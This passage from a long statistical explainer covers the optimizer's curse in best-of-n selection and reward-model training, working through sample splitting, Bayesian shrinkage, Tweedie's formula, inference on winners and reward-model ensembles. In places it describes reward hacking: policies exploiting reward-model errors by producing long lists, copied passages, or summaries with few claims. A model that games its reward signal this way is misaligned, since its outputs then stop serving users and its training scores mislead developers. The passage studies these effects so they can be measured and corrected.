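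For best-of-n, the value of the selected letter is usually what matters, because the user receives that letter. B's score of the winner cannot show whether a low result comes from poor drafts or a poor choice among them. To find that out, the developer also needs the value of the best available draft.

An estimate that is unbiased even for the selected option may still be far off in any one case. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested sample splitting on simulated leaderboards, where the top model's score is inflated in the same way. Splitting lowered the top score by 1.35 percentage points on average and left an average bias of 0.06 points. But the corrected score was still typically off by about 1.6 points, more than with a correction based on resampling.

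Splitting the data also makes the choice worse, because less data goes into it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that if one estimate is more accurate than the other, we have to decide whether to use it to choose an option or to estimate the chosen option's value. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers randomized experiments, doesn't remove this tradeoff either, but notes that swapping the two parts of the data and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision.

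The split has to separate the data used for choosing from the data used for valuing. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) examined a common partial split in programs that decide who should receive a limited resource, where the prediction model is trained on separate data but the program is still evaluated on outcomes that helped to design it. This made the optimistic bias worse. Incomplete separation also limits the double estimator in neural networks. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the best-known version, Double DQN, only partly reduces the bias. It takes its values from an older copy of the network that selects the actions, so the two sets of errors are related.

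### A model that is wrong in the same way every time

The proof assumes that B is unbiased for every option. A new reader's grade may satisfy this, but a reward model's score usually won't. Bastani and colleagues show how large the remaining inflation can be even with complete splitting, which takes four separate samples in their setting. One sample trains the model that guides the choice, and another supplies the cases to choose for. The evaluation needs two more, one to train its own model and one to supply its cases.

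Their simplest example has no noise and unlimited data. Imagine choosing a dose $t$ between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to a maximum of $y_{\max}$ at dose $t_0$, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at the full dose. The data cover all doses evenly, and the analyst fits a straight line through the origin, $\hat{\beta}t$. The least-squares slope is the average of $t$ times the benefit, divided by the average of $t^2$:

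$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/6}{1/3} = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}.$$

The line always rises, so its predicted benefit is highest at a dose of 1, where it equals $\hat{\beta}$. The true benefit at that dose is 0, so all of $\hat{\beta}$ is inflation.

With $t_0 = 0.99$ and $y_{\max} = 1$, the line predicts a benefit of 0.995. It explains 96% of the variation in benefit because it is badly wrong only for the top 1% of doses. A test on random doses would make it look excellent, but the chosen dose is in that top 1%.

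Splitting the data changes nothing here because both halves give exactly the same line. In the two-model test, A minus B would be zero and B minus people would be the full 0.995. A reward model that has learned to reward length, as in Gao and colleagues' example, could fail in a similar way.

### How regularization can supply the error

A more flexible model could fit the bend in the dose example, but flexible models need regularization to keep them from fitting noise. In a second example, Bastani and colleagues show that regularization can cause the same problem even when the model can represent the truth.

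An agency places refugees in either a larger or a smaller city. Each refugee has a characteristic $x$, which is normally distributed with mean zero. The outcome is $bx$ plus noise in either city, with $b$ positive, so placement makes no difference. The model includes one term for $x$ and another for $x$ that applies only in the larger city. Nearly all past refugees went to the larger city, so the two terms are nearly identical in the data. The data show that their coefficients add up to $b$ but provide very little information about how to divide $b$ between them.

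Ridge regression, a standard form of regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. If $b$ is 2, coefficients of 2 and 0 have a penalty of 4, while 1 and 1 have a penalty of 2, so the method divides $b$ equally between the two coefficients. The model then correctly predicts $bx$ for the larger city but wrongly predicts $bx/2$ for the smaller one. A refugee whose $x$ is −1 has a predicted outcome of −2 in the larger city and −1 in the smaller, so the model recommends the smaller city, with a predicted gain of 1. The true gain is 0.

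Everyone with a negative $x$ gets such a promise. Averaged over all refugees, the false gain is

$$\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.20\,b.$$

A second model trained on new refugees would divide $b$ in the same way and confirm the gain. Without the penalty, the division would vary widely between samples. One sample might favor the smaller city and the next the larger, so an independent model would not confirm the gain on average. The penalty turns a model-specific error that splitting can remove into a systematic error that remains after splitting. If the data-collection process stayed fixed, the error would disappear with enough data, because the sample would include enough refugees in the smaller city to determine the division.

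The same could happen with corrections for overfitting in reward models. A penalty pulls the scores of rarely compared responses towards the average. If such a response is very bad, every model retrained with the penalty will overrate it. This does little harm when a better response is available, but it can lead to the bad response being chosen when all the others score poorly.

### How often people evaluate choices this way

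Bastani and colleagues surveyed ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal, to see how researchers estimate the benefits of decisions based on data. A keyword search found 875 papers, and a language model narrowed these to 111, which the team read themselves. In 55 of them, researchers had fitted a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. All but two of these 55 papers relied on model-based evaluation, which uses a model's predictions to estimate what the new decisions would have achieved.

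In 35 of the 53 papers, the same fitted model both made the decision and evaluated it. Only four used a separate evaluation model trained on held-out data. The most common defense was that the model predicted accurately, and the second most common was that its results were stable. The line in the dose example is also accurate and stable. The survey covers one journal and counts papers exposed to the bias, so it doesn't show how many of the reported gains are wrong.

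The refugee simulation, in which models predicted gains of around 60% where none was possible, gives an idea of the size of the error. Each simulated refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal component and a city component, with no interaction between them, so when every city is full, moving people between cities can't change the expected number of jobs. The researchers trained models on 33,000 refugees, used them to place 1,000 others in 43 cities, and repeated this 250 times. All three kinds of model predicted gains, and gradient-boosted trees, a powerful method that overfits easily, predicted the largest.

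They also evaluated the placements with models trained on bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random, with repetition, from the original training data. This removed most of the false gains for one kind of random forest and reduced them for the gradient-boosted trees, though those remained large. It didn't help at all for LASSO, a regularized linear method. The researchers attribute this to LASSO's stability, because its errors were nearly the same each time. But bootstrap samples overlap heavily with the original data, so the simulation doesn't show how much inflation would have survived a split into separate halves, and the evidence on that question comes from the two worked examples.

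The simulation imitated a real program, whose designers have since replied. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-examined their original data with inverse probability weighting. This method uses only refugees who happened to go to the city the algorithm would have picked, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. It therefore uses real outcomes instead of predictions. They also tried two versions that combine real outcomes with predictions.

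The original model predicted that employment would rise by 13.2 percentage points from a base of 33.7%. The new estimates ranged from 9.6 to 14.2 points, and they exceeded the model's prediction when the researchers grouped the smallest cities together to reduce noise. This is good evidence against inflation on the scale of the simulation, but it doesn't rule out moderate inflation, because the 95% interval for the estimate from real outcomes alone ran from −0.4 to 28.8 points.

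Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization may have made their model underestimate how much the right city matters to each refugee, in which case the true gains could be larger than the predicted ones. In the two-city example, the penalty instead made the model predict a difference between the cities where none existed. Regularization can thus bias the estimated value of a choice in either direction, and we can't tell which from the predictions alone.

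Developers of reward models can measure B minus people directly, by showing a panel any chosen letter next to a random draft for the same prompt. Resettlement agencies have a harder time because they can't observe how a refugee would have fared in another city. They have to wait for the few refugees whose actual placement matches the algorithm's choice.

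## Correcting the winning score with a prior

A second reward model or a panel of readers can show how much too high a winning score is, but both cost money. Developers can instead calculate the excess if they know how much true values and errors usually vary. Smith and Winkler propose this remedy for the optimizer's curse and describe it as "disciplined skepticism".

### Choosing by posterior mean

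The remedy treats each score as evidence about a response's true value. It needs a prior, which is the distribution of true values we expect before seeing any scores, and an error model, which gives the probability of each possible score given a response's true value. Bayes' rule combines these with the observed scores to give a posterior distribution for each response's true value. The decision maker chooses the response whose posterior distribution has the highest mean and uses that mean as the forecast of its true value.

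Suppose the prior is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_v^2$, and the error in response $i$'s score is normal with variance $\sigma_i^2$ and independent of everything else. The posterior mean is then

$$E[v_i \mid s_i] = m + r_i\,(s_i - m), \qquad r_i = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_i^2}.$$

The formula moves every score towards the prior mean, and moves it further when the score's reliability $r_i$ is lower. This is called shrinkage. In the running example, the prior mean is 0 and the reliability is 0.5, so a winning score of 2.50 becomes a forecast of 1.25. The prior mean and the score get equal weight because true values and errors have the same variance.

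The posterior distribution also shows how uncertain the forecast is. Its variance is $(1 - r_i)\,\sigma_v^2$, or 0.5 in the running example, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71. A letter that scores 2.50 has about a 4% chance of being worse than the average draft, and the same chance of being worth 2.50 or more.

### Why the expected disappointment is zero

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof. Write $s$ for the whole set of scores, $m_i$ for the posterior mean of response $i$, and $w$ for the response with the highest posterior mean. Once we know the scores, we know which response $w$ is, so the average true value of the chosen response given those scores is simply $m_w$. Averaging over all the sets of scores that could occur gives

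$$E[v_w - m_w] = E\big[\,E[v_w \mid s] - m_w\,\big] = 0.$$

This step uses the law of iterated expectations, so it works even if the distributions aren't normal or the errors aren't independent. But the prior and the error model must be right, because otherwise the calculated $m_w$ is not the real average of $v_w$ given the scores.

The proof is consistent with the theorem that unbiased estimates lead to disappointment, because posterior means are biased in the theorem's sense. A letter worth 2 scores 2 on average, so its posterior mean averages 1. For a letter worth −2, the posterior mean averages −1. Shrinkage therefore underrates excellent letters and overrates terrible ones. But a developer knows a letter's score, not its true value, and among all letters with a given score, the posterior mean equals the average true value.

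The same blog post proves that the new rule also chooses at least as well as any other rule that uses the same scores. If another rule picks response $j$, then

$$E[v_w] - E[v_j] = E[m_w - m_j] \ge 0,$$

because $w$ has the highest posterior mean by definition. Smith and Winkler did not address this question explicitly, according to the post.

### When the correction changes the choice

If all 16 letters have the same prior mean and the same reliability, shrinkage halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The user gets the same letter with a better forecast. In *The optimizer's curse*, a blog post from July, the statistician Gelman (2026) emphasizes that the problem is a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions are worth, not the decisions themselves. The post responds to titotal's introduction to the subject, *The best cause will disappoint you*.

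Even then, the forecast matters when the system has an alternative outside the set. Suppose it could also send a standard letter that a panel has already judged to be worth 1.5. The winning letter has a raw score of 2.50, but its expected value is only 1.25, so the user should get the standard letter. The forecast would also matter if the system automatically sent only letters that seemed good enough.

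When some scores are more reliable than others, correcting them can change which candidate is chosen. Suppose eight readers have graded one letter and a single reader has graded another. Each reader's error has a variance of 2, so the error variance is 0.25 for the first letter's average grade and 2 for the second letter's only grade. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1.

| | Score | Error variance | Reliability | Posterior mean |
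|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter graded by eight readers | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Letter graded by one reader | 2.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The letter with the lower score is the better choice. The other would need a score above 4.8 to overtake it.

Averaged over many such pairs, however, the prior improves the choice less than it improves the forecast. Choosing the letter with the higher raw score gives an average score of 0.82 and an average value of 0.39. Choosing the letter with the higher posterior mean gives an average forecast and an average value of 0.42. The chosen letter is about 10% better on average, and the average disappointment falls from 0.43 to zero.

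Different prior means can also reverse a ranking. If one language model's drafts are worth 0.5 on average and another's −0.5, with the other figures as in the running example, a draft from the first model that scores 1.5 has an expected value of 1.0. A draft from the second model that scores 2.0 has an expected value of only 0.75.

When errors aren't normally distributed, a higher score can imply a lower posterior mean. In the earlier example of right and wrong answers with heavy-tailed errors, an answer that scored 2 had an 86% chance of being right, and one that scored 10 had a 60% chance. Choosing by posterior mean would return the answer that scored 2, but a developer who used the normal formula would pick the one that scored 10. The correction can therefore prevent a downturn only if the error model describes the largest errors correctly.

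### Why selection needs no further adjustment

The formula for the posterior mean does not contain the number of candidates, because learning that a response won doesn't change what its score implies about its value. Many statisticians find this suspicious, since the usual corrections for picking the best result grow with the number of results. Philip Dawid discussed this conflict in 1994. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) quotes his explanation that posterior distributions "are already fully conditioned on the data", and the data determine which response won.

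Senn demonstrates this with simulated drug experiments. Each of the 1,000 runs had ten drugs whose true effects had a variance of 1, measured with an error variance of 4, so the reliability was 0.2. In half the runs, Senn picked one drug at random, and in the other half, he picked the drug with the highest measured effect. He then fitted a line predicting the true effect from the measured one. The slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. Although the winners had higher measurements, a given measurement predicted about the same true effect in both groups.

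According to Senn, the other nine drugs don't matter because the prior already describes the population they came from. If we know that true effects average 0 with a variance of 1, we learn nothing more about that population by measuring nine more drugs. This is a strong assumption, and Dawid himself concluded that Bayesians who dislike the result should think harder about their priors.

A hierarchical model treats part of the prior as unknown. Senn supposes that the drugs belong to a chemical class whose average effect is unknown, so the other drugs' results are evidence about the class. In his example, the leading drug has a measured effect of 3, the others average 1, the error variance is 0.5 and the total prior variance is 1. The simple prior gives the leader a posterior mean of 2. If all the prior variance lies between classes, so that drugs in a class are equally good, the posterior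 mean is 1.27 with five drugs and 1.01 with 100. If half the variance lies between classes, the posterior mean is 2 for any number of drugs. If less than half does, it is slightly above 2.

So the number of candidates can matter after all, because it helps show how good this group is. But the answer depends heavily on how the prior divides the variance, and one class of drugs reveals very little about that division. Reward-model developers can estimate it better because they can compare responses to thousands of prompts.

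Another challenge came from Yekutieli in 2012. *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes by García Rasines, explains it with a university that sees exam grades only for the students it admits. The university can use the ordinary posterior to estimate each admitted student's ability, but it has to allow for the missing low grades when it estimates the average ability at the school those students came from. Estimating the value of the winning letter in best-of-n is like the first problem, because each letter has its own true value. The problem is like the second if a developer keeps only the winning scores and uses them to estimate how good the language model's drafts are in general.

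### Estimating the prior from the scores

Developers rarely know the prior in advance, but an empirical Bayes method can estimate it from the same scores that it then corrects. In the simplest version, the developer estimates the variance of true values by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores. If the scores have a variance of 2 and the errors a variance of 1, the estimated variance of true values is 1 and the reliability is 0.5.

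Sixteen scores are too few to estimate the variance well. In the running example, their sample variance would usually fall between 0.8 and 3.7. On about 6% of prompts it would be below 1, which would imply that true values don't vary. Pooling 400 prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average, would estimate the variance to within about 0.07. Pooling assumes that drafts vary about equally for every prompt. A hierarchical model can instead give each prompt its own variance and shrink those variances towards a common value.

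Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version is for cases where the prior mean is unknown. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, it shrinks the estimates towards a weighted average of the overall prior mean and the mean of the current estimates.

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* posted an example with ten boxes of gold coins that is easy to check by hand. The first box is accurately labeled 50. Each of the other nine has a label equal to the number of coins inside plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. These labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Which box should we take?

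The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, leaving 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the reliability is 0.07. The label of 60 therefore shrinks to 49.4, and the first box is slightly better. The other nine boxes in fact held 45 coins each, so the method got the right answer, but with some luck. If the average and highest label had been the same but the variance had been 100, the estimate for the top box would have been 52.4 and we would have taken it.

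These calculations assume that true values are normally distributed. Tweedie's formula, which Robbins reported in 1956, allows any prior as long as the errors are normal with a known variance $\sigma_e^2$. Let $f(s)$ be the density of scores, found by averaging over all possible true values. Differentiating the normal density of the errors multiplies it by $(v - s)/\sigma_e^2$, so

$$f'(s) = f(s)\,\frac{E[v \mid s] - s}{\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad E[v \mid s] = s + \sigma_e^2\,\frac{d}{ds}\log f(s).$$

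The prior no longer appears in the formula, and the correction depends only on how steeply the density of scores is rising or falling. Where the density is falling, more of the responses with a given score got there through upward errors than through downward ones. In the running example, the scores are normal with variance 2, so the slope of $\log f$ at 2.50 is −1.25 and the formula gives 1.25 again.

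*Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (Efron, 2011) examines the formula as a correction for the largest of many estimates. In one of its examples, which García Rasines reproduces, 5,000 true values come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. High true values are much more common under this distribution than under a normal one. A score of 6 implies an average true value of about 5, but a normal prior with the same mean and variance would shrink the score too far, to 3.5.

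To apply the formula, Efron sorted the scores into equal bins and fitted a smooth curve to the logarithms of the counts. According to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, geneticists use the same approach for the effects of large numbers of genetic variants. The approach suits a developer with thousands of scores, but the winner lies at the far end of the curve, where the fit has the fewest scores to use.

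### How overfitting defeats the correction

All these methods need the variance of the errors. An overfitted reward model predicts its training comparisons very well, so a developer who judged its accuracy by them would underestimate that variance and think the scores more reliable than they are.

Suppose the developer assumes the error variance is 0.25 when it is 1. With the correct prior variance of 1, the assumed reliability is 0.8, so the formula gives the winning letter a value of 2.0 when it is worth 1.25. The correction removes only 0.50 of the 1.25 by which the raw score was too high.

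Estimating the prior from the scores makes the forecast worse. The scores have a variance of 2, and subtracting the error variance of 0.25 leaves an estimated 1.75 for true values. This treats the fitted noise as real differences between letters, so reliability appears to be 0.875 and the forecast rises to 2.19. Tweedie's formula gives the same result because it multiplies the slope of −1.25 by the same error variance.

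If overfitting affects some responses more than others, the correction can also pick the wrong one. In the example of the two graded letters, the one that scored 2.5 had an error variance of 2. If we had assumed 0.25 instead, its posterior mean would be 2.0, and it would beat the letter whose posterior mean is 1.6. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusting the estimates just produces new estimates with the same problem. The proof shows that this is wrong when the prior and error model are right. But any mistakes in them become errors in the posterior means, and choosing the highest posterior mean favors the responses whose posterior means are most inflated by those mistakes.

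Estimating reliability from the correlation between two reward models trained on separate data only partly solves the problem, because this method treats the models' shared systematic error as true value.

It is safer to estimate reliability from people's judgments. The developer scores a random sample of responses, has people judge them, and fits a line predicting the judgments from the scores. The slope is the reliability, and it accounts for both systematic and model-specific error. The judgments can be noisy as long as they are right on average. In the running example, if each judgment has an error with a standard deviation of 1, 400 responses are enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.09 and the forecast for a letter scoring 2.50 to within about 0.2. But only about 15 of those responses would score above 2.50, so the forecast depends on the relationship staying linear at high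 scores. The developer can check this by adding some high-scoring responses to the sample. By Dawid's argument, choosing responses by their scores does not bias the relationship between scores and judgments.

### Inference without a prior

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) corrects the winning estimate using only the sizes of the errors and their correlations, without assuming anything about how true values vary. The method treats the true values as fixed and calculates how high the winner's score would tend to be, given that it won.

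The winning letter's score must exceed the runner-up's. So if the errors are independent, then for any true value we might guess, the winning score follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The estimate is the true value for which the observed score would be the median of that distribution. It is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true values are. We can't aim for an estimate that is right on average in problems of this kind. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that no unbiased estimate exists for an effect that researchers report only when it is statistically significant, and cites a similar result for choosing the better of two treatments.

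The estimates look very different from shrunken ones. The table is for a winning score of 2.50 and errors with a standard deviation of 1:

| Runner-up's score | Median-unbiased estimate | Posterior mean in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.47 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 2.40 | 1.25 |
| 1.8 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 2.3 | −0.80 | 1.25 |

A clear winner keeps almost all of its score, while a narrow winner's score falls below zero. Both columns can be right. The estimates in the middle column are too high as often as too low over many repetitions with the same letters, but a developer who knows the prior and sees a particular set of scores should still expect 1.25.

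The method can work poorly in practice when the winner's lead is narrow. Andrews and colleagues applied it to an experiment on fundraising letters offering to match donations. The median-unbiased estimate of revenue for the most successful offer was negative, which is impossible, and the 95% interval ran from −$47.66 to $1.42. Their alternative, the projection method, widens the ordinary interval enough to cover all the options at once. For 16 letters, that means 2.95 standard deviations on either side of the score instead of 1.96. The wider interval avoids extreme results but stays wide even when the winner is obvious.

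They therefore propose a hybrid, which applies the first method within a slightly wider projection interval and accepts a small, limited bias. In the fundraising experiment, the hybrid interval was no wider than the ordinary one and excluded both zero and the uncorrected estimate. However, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid can't return to the ordinary interval when one option stands out, and in the simulations of *Valuing Winners* its intervals were too wide.

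Andrews and colleagues also tested how much harm a wrong prior does. They simulated choosing the best third of neighborhoods in each of 50 American urban areas, ranked by the later incomes of children who grow up in them. They took published estimates as the truth and added realistic errors. Ordinary 95% intervals for the chosen neighborhoods almost never contained the truth. Empirical Bayes intervals based on a normal prior contained it less than 1% of the time in some areas and more than 90% in others, while the hybrid intervals contained it about 95% of the time in every area. But the empirical Bayes estimates were usually the closest to the truth, so an imperfect prior can produce good estimates with very misleading intervals.

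The bootstrap also avoids a prior. Gelman, Rogard and Lu proposed it in 2007, alongside a hierarchical Bayesian correction, for decision trees with a separate choice on each of many branches. They worked independently of Smith and Winkler. In the simplest form, we treat the observed scores as true values, add simulated errors, select the highest result and measure how far it exceeds its score before the error was added. In the running example, the average excess would be 1.02, which would lower the forecast from 2.50 to 1.48. This corrects too little because the observed scores are more spread out than the true values, so the best letter looks easier to identify than it is.

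None of these methods picks a better letter. Andrews and colleagues say that they take the rule for choosing as given and evaluate the choice it produces. *Valuing Winners* compares several corrections and finds none that is best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimates did best at the separate task of choosing the best option, because they use all the data.

### Where the prior comes from

A very wide prior, which someone with little information might choose to be neutral, amounts to a confident claim that excellent letters are common. With a prior variance of 100, the reliability in the running example would appear to be 0.99, and a score of 2.50 would shrink only to 2.48. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* asks how a prior that leaves the scores almost unchanged can satisfy a proof that disappointment is zero. The answer is that if true values really varied that much,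 the best of 16 letters would usually be far ahead of the others. The winner would score almost 18 on average, and that score would be only 0.18 too high. García Rasines concludes that the choice of prior matters more when there has been selection, and that it's unclear what an uninformative prior would be.

Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, similarly complains that priors that carry little information about a particular effect are "infinitely informative about themselves". It could take hundreds or thousands of true drug effects to establish the shape of a normal prior from data. Adding another level to the model moves the problem to that level's prior. Hayashi (2025) notes that the results also depend on the prior chosen for the prior's parameters, and uses Efron's correction to avoid choosing one.

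Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from and offers a method that doesn't use them. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value $v_c$ and chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error before falling below it. If $e_i$ is the typical size of the error in option $i$'s score, its robustness is

$$h_i = \frac{s_i - v_c}{e_i}.$$

For the two graded letters, the typical errors are 0.5 and 1.41. If the minimum is 1, the letter that scored 2.0 has a robustness of 2.0 and the one that scored 2.5 has a robustness of 1.06, so the letter with the more accurate score wins, as it did with the prior. If the minimum is 2.2, the first letter has no robustness and the second wins. The second letter wins whenever the minimum is between about 1.73 and 2.5.

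Ben-Haim proves that under certain conditions, the most robust option is also the one most likely to be acceptable, even if nobody knows the exact probabilities. In his examples, however, the true value's distribution is centered on the score, as a very wide prior implies, which leaves out the tendency of high scores to be too high. When all the errors are the same size, choosing the most robust option means picking the highest score, and the method gives no corrected forecast. It is useful for choosing between scores of different accuracy when the user has a clear minimum standard, but it doesn't correct the winner's tendency to fall short of its score.

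Chris Smith, a former charity analyst and not the Smith of Smith and Winkler, makes a broader criticism in a 2019 post listed on the *Optimizer's curse* page of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. He accepts the mathematics but argues that the Bayesian solution is often unworkable because the data for a prior don't exist. For example, treating mild worm infections may look very cost-effective, but only if one extrapolates from a study of a place with much heavier infections. Expressing that kind of ignorance as a precise distribution could make a guess look like a correction. The post recommends comparing several models and distrusting all of them.

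Other forum users replied that people can always state a prior and test how much the ranking depends on it. They added that other ways of choosing have a similar problem because an option that looks good under most models may also have got there by luck. Both replies are reasonable, but neither supplies the missing data. A forecast based on a guessed prior has zero expected disappointment only if the guess is right.

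Reward models are an easier case than charities, because developers can generate thousands of responses to familiar kinds of prompt and ask people to judge a sample. This gives them a prior and an error variance that they can check. Those estimates become unreliable when a long search or reinforcement learning produces responses unlike any in the sample. If the score's reliability is 0.5 on ordinary letters, it may be very different for a letter that got its score in a way no ordinary letter does.

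## Combining several reward models

A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and average their scores so that errors peculiar to one model partly cancel. Averaging makes the scores more accurate, so the user also tends to get a better letter, whereas shrinkage usually corrects only the top letter's forecast without changing which letter ranks first.

### What averaging removes

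Suppose a developer trains $m$ reward models in the same way, each on its own sample of comparisons of the same size. As in the two-model test, a letter worth $v$ gets the score $v + c + e_j$ from model $j$. The average score still contains all of the systematic error $c$, but the model-specific errors $e_j$ are independent, so the variance of their average is only $1/m$ of the variance of one. The error variance of the average score is therefore

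$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}.$$

With the earlier split of the running example, this is $0.4 + 0.6/m$. For 16 candidates, the formula for expected disappointment then gives:

| Number of models | Error variance | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2.30 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 2.18 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
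| 10 | 0.46 | 2.13 | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 2.09 | 1.49 | 0.60 |

Five models remove about 0.50 of the disappointment, and the next five remove only 0.07. No number of models brings it below 0.60.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The gap in true value between training against the average of $m$ reward models and training against the true values shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero over training runs, which rules out systematic error.

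The floor can also be expressed in terms of correlation. If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, then $m$ models are worth only $m/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$ models with independent errors. In the running example $\rho$ is 0.4, so five models are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no ensemble, however large, is worth more than 2.5. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) measured four real reward models and found that they were worth about 1.5 independent ones. However, they had to use another reward model as the standard of true value, and they prove that independent noise in the standard can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the models. The real figure could therefore be higher because of such noise, or lower if the standard shares the ensemble's mistakes.

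All of this assumes that each model has its own full-sized set of comparisons. But a developer with five such sets could also train one model on all of them. If model-specific variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, that single model has a variance of 0.6/5, or 0.12, the same as the average of five models. Dividing one dataset among five models also gains nothing, because each model's variance rises to 3.0 and averaging brings it back to 0.6. In practice, dividing the data would probably do harm, because models trained on very few comparisons learn almost nothing.

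Most ensembles therefore train every member on the same comparisons and vary only the random seed. This averages out the error from the seed, but an accidental choice in the labels still affects every member. Suppose half of the model-specific variance in the running example comes from the labels and half from the seed. Five models trained on the same comparisons would then reduce the disappointment from 1.25 to 1.01, and an unlimited number would reduce it to 0.95.

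### Mean, median, minimum

The mean is not the only way to combine scores. Suppose five reward models score two letters, and one of the models badly overrates letter B:

| | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.36 |
| Letter B | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 5.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

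The mean picks B because of one model's mistake, and the other three rules pick A. If all five models had scored B at about 3, B would have won under every rule.

The scores need a common zero before they are combined, because each reward model has its own arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose one of five models scores every letter for a prompt 10 points lower than it would on the common scale. Each letter's mean falls by 2 and the ranking by mean stays the same, but the minimum now always comes from that model, and the other four have no influence. The median has a similar problem when all the constants are far apart, because it always comes from the model with the middle constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small centering penalty in training to prevent this. Differences in scale matter even for the mean, since a model whose scores are twice as spread out has twice the weight.

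If model-specific errors are normal and equally large for every letter, the mean is the best rule. Averaging five models leaves a model-specific variance of 0.12 in the running example, compared with 0.17 for the median and 0.27 for the minimum. The minimum would appear to remove the disappointment, but only by coincidence. It lowers every letter's score by about 0.90 on average, which in this example brings the winner's score down to about 1.4, roughly what the letter is worth. That letter is still slightly worse than the one the mean would have picked. The cautious rules are worth using only when a few scores have much larger errors than the rest, as with letter B.

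### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment of 2023, with five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds, is still the most informative one on where the members of an ensemble should differ. The researchers had the 25 almost equally accurate reward models score each other's choices. The figures below are for summaries of Reddit posts and the largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters:

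| Who scores the summary | Random summary | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that picked it | 0.67 | 2.45 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.26 |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.02 |

Selection gained 1.78 when measured with the model that picked the summary. The measured gain was 11% lower with models that shared its pretraining and 24% lower with models that had different pretraining. More than half of the inflation that this comparison can detect therefore came from the pretraining run, and a second model built from the same pretrained model would have missed that part. The gap was no smaller for large reward models than for small ones. Unlike in the two-model test with split data, all 25 models were trained on the same comparisons, so this test could not detect the effect of noisy labels.

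They then built ensembles of five. The next table shows how often the selected response beat an ordinary, unselected one, using the mean score:

| Task | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Chatbot answers, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The rule for combining scores mattered less than which reward models were in the ensemble. For the summaries, the ensemble whose members had different pretraining won 90.0% of the time with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. With the smallest reward models, the more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean.

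The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on the comparisons. Its ratings also favored both kinds of ensemble over single models, but the advantage of different pretraining was significant only on the summaries.

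Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. With the smallest reward models, reducing the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score for the chatbot from 1.03 to −0.35 when a single model supplied the reward. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds.

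No ensemble prevented the errors that all its members made. The responses still included the lists and long summaries described earlier, and the summaries also copied longer passages from the original posts. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims is rarely wrong. Ensembles helped least on that task. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but reinforcement learning produces responses far from that boundary, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

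### A more optimistic result

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also from 2023, reports that ensembles can practically eliminate downturns. The experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model providing both the labels and the true values. The main ensembles had five 44-million-parameter members, trained on identical data with different seeds. In one condition, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

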